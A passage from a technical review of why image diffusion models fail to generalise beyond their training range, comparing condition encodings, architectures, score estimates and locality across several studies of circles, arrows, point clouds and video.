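| Size, radii 5.5 to 8.5, 2026 | transformer | 1 pixel | 0.5 pixels | 0.3 to 0.5 pixels | 1.1 to 1.7 | at least 88% |
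| Arrows, missing arc, 2026 | transformer | 90° | 45° | 5° | 9 | four runs in ten succeed |
| Arrows, missing arc, 2026 | U-Net | 90° | 45° | 5° | 9 | 11.2% |

The 2024 gap took up 19% of a 32-pixel canvas, while the gaps in the 2026 position test take up 1.8% of a 64-pixel canvas, or about one pixel. Both pass marks are about 3% of the canvas, so the position scores differ mainly because the 2024 gap was about ten times as wide relative to the canvas. Liang and colleagues found that accuracy fell gradually as they widened the gap, which is compatible with good results at about one pixel.

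Gap width does not explain everything, because some transformers filled the missing arc, which is a much harder test by this ratio. Architecture is a plausible second reason. Sethi and colleagues trained a U-Net of the same size as their transformer on the same arrows. It passed every test between trained angles but scored 11.2% in the missing arc, the same as the nearest-value baseline. It also did worse than the transformer on size outside the range (21.2%) but better on count (79.6%). Liang and colleagues also used a U-Net, which may partly explain their negative result. Their models received the coordinates in a different encoding, which could also have had an effect.

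In an earlier workshop study from February 2024, the same group (Liang and colleagues) removed about 3.5% or 10% of the bumps from the middle of the canvas. If the holes were square, they were about six and ten pixels wide. The models filled both holes fairly well, with only slightly lower accuracy in the larger one. Liang and colleagues thought this might show an exceptional ability to interpolate or extrapolate, or else to compose. Every row and column still appeared in training, so the result does not conflict with the later failure on a band that removed whole columns.

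Neither group trained a transformer on bumps or crossed stripes with a six-pixel band missing. Training both a transformer and a U-Net on those images, from several random initializations, would show how much of the 2024 result depends on architecture.

### Eight pre-trained models

Sethi and colleagues also tested eight pre-trained text-to-image models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2 klein. The prompts described red circles on a white background and specified their number (one to ten), position (one of nine) or diameter (one of six, between 10% and 90% of the image width). For rotation, the prompts described an arrow pointing in one of eight compass directions. A diameter counted as correct if it was within 25% of the one requested, and an angle if it was within 22.5°.

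FLUX.2 klein did best on three of the four factors, with 58.0% on count, 89.4% on position and 74.4% on rotation. Several older models scored at chance on position. The two PixArt models scored 11.1%, or one in nine, the score a model would get by always putting the circle in the same place.

No model did better than chance on size. When the requested diameter grew by 100 pixels, the drawn diameter grew by 1 to 8 pixels on average. The size scores of 11% to 32% mostly reflect the loose pass mark. If the six diameters are evenly spaced, a model that always drew a circle 70% as wide as the image would pass on three of them.

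These scores are not comparable with those of the small models, because the requests and pass marks differ and the pre-trained models did not learn from drawings of this kind. More importantly, nobody knows which values their training data contained. They have probably seen circles of every size, so their failure on size may have nothing to do with extrapolation. They may never have learned to connect a stated diameter with a drawn one, since few captions on the web give an object's width as a percentage of the picture.

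The unknown training data may matter a good deal for counting. Jeong and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3 tended to be more accurate at counts that appear more often in the captions of LAION-2B, a large public collection of web images. Its counting stayed unreliable when they trained it further on their own scenes.

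## Why values outside the training range are harder

Training penalises errors only on the conditions in the training set and on noisy versions of the matching images. If a network is trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels and then given a radius of 25, both the number and the partly denoised images of a large circle that it must process during generation fall outside what it was trained on.

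Radius 12.5 never occurs in training either, but there the trained values on both sides limit how far a smooth answer can stray. Suppose some property of the picture is a smooth function of the radius, with a second derivative of at most $M$. Estimate it with a straight line through two trained values a distance $h$ apart. The largest possible errors are

$$\tfrac{1}{8}Mh^2 \text{ halfway between them, and } \tfrac{1}{2}Md(d+h) \text{ at a distance } d \text{ beyond the outer one.}$$

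With $h=1$ and $d=5$, these are $M/8$ and $15M$, so the largest possible error at radius 25 is 120 times as large as at 12.5. Networks don't fit straight lines, but any smooth way of continuing a pattern has a similar problem.

A pixel 23 pixels from the centre shows background in every training image, because no training circle reaches it. A network that had learned a separate rule for each pixel would leave it blank at every radius. A radius within the training range, such as 12.5, is easier because the pixels near the circle's edge lay inside some training circles and outside others. The models in the Visual Generative Lab reliably drew circles up to a radius of 24, so they must have learned something more general, for example that the edge lies at the requested distance from the centre. How far such a rule works beyond the training range seems to depend partly on how the network receives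 the radius.

### How the condition encodes a number

Sethi and colleagues compared three encodings. The linear one multiplies the requested value $v$ by 256 learned weights and adds a constant to each result. The sinusoidal one has no learned weights and consists of 128 pairs of waves:

$$\big(\cos\omega_k v,\ \sin\omega_k v\big),\qquad \omega_k=10000^{-k/128},\quad k=0,\dots,127$$

The rotary encoding starts from a learned vector and rotates each pair of its entries by the angle $\omega_k v$. In all three cases, learned layers then turn the code into the vector that enters the transformer. All the models drew the trained values correctly, but their accuracy outside the training range differed greatly:

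| Encoding | Size | Rotation | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 51.5% | 68.0% | 52.5% |
| Rotary | 9.9% | 38.1% | 36.3% |
| Sinusoidal | 7.1% | 26.6% | 20.4% |
| Nearest-value baseline | 7.1% | 11.2% | 0% |

The sinusoidal model scored the same as the baseline on size. The rotary model scored barely higher, although it reached 95.3% when interpolating between trained radii one pixel apart. A model can therefore interpolate size well across a small gap and still fail almost everywhere outside the training range.

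Radius 25 shows what the encodings do differently. In the linear code, the trained radii lie along a straight line at equal intervals, and 25 lies further along the same line. Its code is exactly twice the code for 20 minus the code for 15. The sinusoidal code has no single direction of this kind, because its waves repeat at different rates:

| Part of the code | Radii 5 to 20 | Radius 25 |
|---|---|---|
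| Linear | 5 to 20 along a line | 25 on the same line |
| Fastest wave pair, repeats every 6.3 pixels | more than two full turns | same as radii 6.2, 12.4 and 18.7 |
| Middle pair, repeats every 63 pixels | 29° to 115° | 143°, with the same sine as radius 6.4 |
| Slower pair, repeats every 628 pixels | 3° to 11° | 14°, almost a straight continuation |

The slow waves encode the fact that 25 is larger than 20, but they change little over the training range, and the network can fit the trained radii without relying on them. The faster waves give conflicting signals, some of which indicate small circles.

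Distances between codes also show that, with the sinusoidal code, a modest step beyond the training range gives the network a very unfamiliar input. The straight-line distance between the codes for 20 and 25 is about 85% of the distance between the codes for 5 and 20. In the linear code, it is a third.

In an appendix, Sethi and colleagues plot the vectors that enter the transformer for radii from 1 to 24, reduced to three dimensions. The linear model's vectors follow a smooth path that rarely turns back, while the sinusoidal model's path is longer and winding. They offer the plot only as a qualitative illustration, with one model per encoding. The plot ends at radius 24, where the linear models still succeed, so it doesn't show whether the path changes at the radii where those models fail.

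Rotation needs a different explanation. The "linear" rotation model encodes the angle with sine and cosine, which keeps 0° and 359° close together, so the missing arc has trained angles on both sides. The sinusoidal model receives the angle as a fraction of a full turn. Even its fastest wave covers only 57° over the whole circle, so the path of its code hardly winds. But the code puts 0° and 359° at opposite ends, which splits the missing arc into two parts, each with trained angles on only one side. This split probably explains the sinusoidal model's lower score.

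A model trained on position and rotation together had an even harder task. Its training data contained only four angles, 90° apart, and the angle encoding did not fully wrap around at 360°. Given angles within 30° of 0°, the model drew nearly every arrow at the closest trained angle and scored 0%. The sparse training angles and the encoding could each have caused this.

### Numbers written as text

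Sethi and colleagues also replaced the numeric code with a sentence stating the value, which they passed through CLIP, a text encoder trained on images and their captions. They froze the encoder and trained only the layers after it. The model still drew every trained size and angle correctly. Between trained values, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 13.3% for size and from 100% to 60.9% for rotation. Outside the trained range, it was 0% for size and 8.4% for rotation.

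The scores between trained values are well below those of the nearest-value baseline, which gets about 70% for size and 100% for rotation, so the model was not reliably returning even the closest trained value. A frozen text encoder doesn't necessarily place a sentence about 12.5 pixels between sentences about 12 and 13, and the training loss doesn't correct this for sentences that never occur in training. The result comes from one run per factor, but the fall in size accuracy is too large to dismiss easily. It also shows that trained values on both sides of a new value help only if the code places them near it.

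### Could the encoding explain the 2024 results?

The positional encoding may have contributed to the poor interpolation reported in 2024, because in its fastest waves column 16 is almost half a cycle from both edges of the six-pixel gap. The slower waves only partly offset this. If Liang and colleagues used a code like the sinusoidal one above, the code for column 16 would be about 83% as far from each edge's code as the two edge codes are from each other. With a linear code, the figure would be 50%.

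Nobody has tested this. The sinusoidal comparison in the Visual Generative Lab used transformers, and its gaps of about one pixel between trained sizes were too narrow to be conclusive. Retraining the 2024 U-Net on the same images with plain numerical coordinates would settle the question. Plain coordinates might not be enough, since the 2025 digit decoder failed in its 40° gap despite a smooth angle code.

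### When one factor leaves the range

A model with fully separate factors should draw an object of the right size and shape even when the requested position is unfamiliar. Sethi and colleagues tested this with models trained on two factors at once, using 75% of the combinations. For position, they trained on columns up to 7 pixels right of the centre and requested objects at 14 pixels. For size, they trained on radii of 6 to 14 and requested 16 and 18. The table shows how well the models drew the other factor, whose values all came from the training range.

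| Factor outside the range | Factor scored | Accuracy with both in range | Accuracy with one outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | size | 99.7% | 8.9% |
| Position | shape | 100% | 33.0% |
| Position | rotation | 100% | 54.4% |
| Position | colour | 100% | 99.9% |
| Size | position | 100% | 100% |
| Size | shape | 93.7% | 99.4% |
| Rotation | position | 100% | 100% |

A position outside the training range reduces accuracy on size, shape and often rotation, but a size or angle outside the range doesn't reduce accuracy on position. Accuracy on size was already only 21.8% when the requested size was outside the range, and it fell to 2.8% when the position was too.

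Models trained on three or four factors behaved similarly, although accuracy fell by different amounts. In two runs with identical factors, an unfamiliar position reduced size accuracy to 31% and shape accuracy to 20% in one run, and to 85% and 60% in the other. In a single run with four factors, shape accuracy fell to 32% while colour accuracy stayed at 100%. When the size was unfamiliar instead, all these models still got position and shape right every time.

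The results could mean that the network represents position jointly with size and shape, at least outside the training range. But the damage might also arise later, when the network draws the object. A misshapen object usually fails the tests for size, shape and rotation, because all three depend on its outline, but its average colour can still be correct. In the four-factor model, 65% of the images with only the position outside the range contained an object that matched none of the shapes. An oversized circle, however, still has a clear centre and a recognisable shape. The asymmetry may therefore be due as much to the measurements as to how the network represents the factors.

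A factorized representation within the training range does not guarantee independent control outside it. The 2024 tests of orthogonal codes could not have detected interference between factors outside that range, because every position on their wrapped canvas lay within it. A claim that a model has factorized position and size needs to state the range of values over which it holds.

### Exact and learned scores

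The condition and the noisy image are both unfamiliar to the model. Measuring how much harm the noisy images can do by themselves requires a test in which every condition is familiar. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test, using points in a plane instead of images.

They trained a conditional diffusion model on three clouds of points, all centred at zero. The base cloud $P_0$ has a variance of 1 in both directions. The cloud $P_1$ has a variance of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and $P_2$ has the reverse. The aim is to combine the two changes into a cloud that is wide in both directions, with density

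$$P(x)\ \propto\ \frac{P_1(x)\,P_2(x)}{P_0(x)}$$

A diffusion model's noise estimate is a rescaled version of the *score*, the gradient of the logarithm of the density. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum, so the score of the combined cloud is

$$S = S_1 + S_2 - S_0$$

For centred Gaussian clouds, the inverse variances combine in the same way. In each direction they give $\tfrac{1}{10}+1-1=\tfrac{1}{10}$, so the target has variance 10 both horizontally and vertically. In this example, the rule also holds at every noise level, because each change affects only one coordinate. If generation fails, the cause must be the learned scores or the numerical procedure.

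The target contains many points that the training data almost never cover. About one in ten of its points is more than 3.2 units from zero in both directions. In $P_1$ and $P_2$, only about five in 10,000 are that far out, and in $P_0$ far fewer, so errors in those regions contribute almost nothing to the training loss.

Soiffer and colleagues compared the learned scores with exact ones computed from the formula. They also changed $P_0$ to a cloud with a variance of 10 in both directions, which places the target inside the training data. The table gives the sliced Wasserstein distance between the generated points and the target, where lower is better. The last column adds a correction that runs 16 candidates in parallel, weights them by how well they should fit the target, and resamples them.

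| Scores | Target inside the training data | Target outside | Outside, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from 100 samples | 0.354 | 0.966 | 2.918 |
| Learned from 1,000 samples | 0.109 | 0.558 | 2.721 |
| Learned from 10,000 samples | 0.075 | 0.395 | 1.970 |
| Exact | 0.035 | 0.112 | 0.113 |

Relative to the target's width, the exact scores do equally well inside and outside the training range. Their error outside is 0.112, about 3.2 times the error inside, but the target is also 3.2 times as wide. With 10,000 samples, the learned scores' error grows by a factor of 5.3, which is more than the wider target explains. The correction doesn't change the results with exact scores, but it makes the results with learned scores much worse because it selects candidates according to errors in the scores.

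Without the correction, the damage is moderate, and a model trained on only 100 samples does no worse outside the training data than inside it once the width is accounted for. "Catastrophic" mainly describes the corrected results. The comparison still identifies the score estimates as the cause, because the rule is sound and nothing else changes.

In another version of the test, the base cloud has a variance of 1.1, and the rule no longer holds exactly at intermediate noise levels. Even exact scores then give an initial error of 0.638, which the correction reduces to 0.082 with 256 candidates. With scores learned from 10,000 samples, the same correction raises the error from 0.852 to 2.832. The correction can therefore repair a fault in the rule if the scores are accurate, but it cannot repair inaccurate scores.

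The test combines known conditions by a formula, so it never gives the model a new condition, as a request for an unseen radius would. But it does show that a network can learn every training condition well and still fail on noisy inputs that training rarely covered.

### Requests that are new only as a whole

Some of Bradley's models drew more objects than any training image contained, even though this looks like extrapolation. Bradley explains this with *local conditional scores*. The score at a pixel is local if it depends only on a limited set of pixels and the few conditions relevant to them. For images of objects at stated locations, these are normally the nearby pixels and locations.

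Suppose each condition $c_j$ controls its own set of pixels $M_j$, and the sets don't overlap. The images then follow

$$p(x\mid c_1,\dots,c_K)=p(x_{\text{rest}})\prod_{j=1}^{K}p(x_{M_j}\mid c_j)$$

where $x_{\text{rest}}$ contains the pixels that no requested condition controls. Bradley proved that images follow this formula exactly when their scores have the matching local form. A network with such scores can draw seven objects after training on three, because each region still contains at most one object and one relevant condition. The number seven is outside the training range, but no part of the picture is.

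To test this, Bradley removed one location at a time from the condition and measured how the score changed at different pixels. In the model that generalized from three objects to seven, the pixels around each object responded only to that object's location at high noise. In the models that failed, they responded to several distant locations or to none. At low noise, all the models relied mostly on nearby pixels and largely ignored the condition. Across seven models at three stages of training, those that responded more locally to the condition also generalized further beyond the object counts in their training data.

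Changing the architecture provides stronger evidence than this correlation. Bradley's local model divides a 128-pixel image into cells 8 pixels wide. For each cell, it denoises a 40-pixel patch using only the locations inside the patch, then keeps the central cell. After training on images with a single object, an ordinary model always drew one object, even when the requested number was zero. The local version could draw up to five, although some of them merged. In a related experiment, enlarging the patches to the full image removed the advantage, which suggests that locality was responsible.

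Crowding limits the method because, when objects stand close together, a patch contains an arrangement absent from single-object training images. Bradley suggests that models trained on more objects may learn small clusters and then combine them. This would be consistent with the finding that a model trained on one to five objects could place ten.

Locality helps less with size, because the radius determines where every part of a circle's edge belongs and so can't be divided among patches. This is true even though the edges of circles of radius 20 and 25 look almost the same within a small patch. Over five pixels, the first curves away from a straight line by 0.16 pixels and the second by 0.13. The local architecture would not obviously help with unfamiliar positions either, because the network receives each patch's location on the canvas and has no training on objects in patches beyond the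 trained area.

Some models extrapolate even when their conditions are not tied to particular places in the image. One of Bradley's models, trained on scenes with up to five objects and given only a list of colours, sometimes produced seven correctly coloured objects. The threshold for success was low, at 25% of the images, and Bradley counted the objects by hand in 64 images per setting. She suggests that the factors may be separate in the network's internal features even when they share pixels, though this is harder to verify.

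### Video models and the closest example

Velocity is a more direct test of values outside the range. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video generators on a two-dimensional simulation of moving and colliding objects. Simple mechanical laws determine every video, much as a formula determines every bump image. In the simplest case, one ball moves horizontally at a constant speed. In the tests outside the range, the balls move much faster than in training, according to *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025), which used the same kind of data.

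Kang and colleagues found that with more data and larger models, generalization was perfect within the training distribution and improved steadily on new combinations, but failed outside the distribution. They concluded that the models were imitating the closest training example, which they call "case-based" generalization, rather than applying general physical rules. Colour had the most influence on which example a model imitated, followed by size, velocity and shape.

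This adds motion to the factors on which extrapolation fails, and scale alone did not help there either. The order of priorities also suggests that some factors count more than others in determining what is "closest". A video model may keep the colour right but copy the wrong speed. The nearest-value baseline handles one factor at a time, so it cannot capture this trade-off.

With still images, however, the networks did more than imitate training examples. Even the large circles that failed the size test matched the request better than a copy of the largest trained circle would, so those networks continued the pattern beyond the training range, but not far enough.

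### How the explanations compare

The encoding had some of the largest effects among the design choices that Sethi and colleagues varied. In their linear regression on 103 results covering all four factors, the sinusoidal encoding lowered accuracy outside the range by about 41 points relative to the linear encoding, and the rotary encoding lowered it by about 34. Working in latent space lowered it by about 35 points. Accuracy between trained values did not reliably predict accuracy outside the range, because the two correlated only weakly for size and position, and accuracy between trained values was always 100% for rotation.

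A good encoding is not enough for a model to extrapolate. The U-Net and the latent models also had the linear encoding but still did poorly on size and rotation. The ten rotation runs shared their encoding, architecture and training data, yet only four filled the missing arc. Their random starts must have led them to different continuations that fitted the training data equally well. The encoding alone cannot explain this difference, but one would expect it when the loss does not determine the output outside the training range.

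The way the condition enters the network also affects extrapolation, but the effect differs by factor. Sethi and colleagues tested a variant that used the condition to rescale the network's activity at every layer instead of adding it as an extra vector. Average accuracy outside the training range rose from 29.7% to 61.5% for position and from 52.5% to 72.5% for count, but fell from 51.5% to 31.0% for size and from 68.0% to 58.5% for rotation. Most settings had three runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but the results give little support to the idea that one design extrapolates well on every factor.

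It is harder to tell how much of the failure comes from errors on unfamiliar noisy images and how much from the encoding, because an ordinary request for radius 25 involves both. To separate them, one could start with a correct circle of radius 25, add enough noise to leave its outline only faintly visible, and let the model finish the picture. If the circle kept its size, the failure would lie mainly in the early steps, where the network has to get the size from the condition. If it shrank or turned square, the network would also be mishandling large circles already visible in its input.

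Bradley's measurements give some reason to expect the circle to keep its size, because the condition mattered most at high noise and nearby pixels mattered most later. Deschenaux and colleagues' results give some support too, because guidance produced circles in a gap where no training image had one. But both results concern the position of objects, and neither involves an object larger than any in training.
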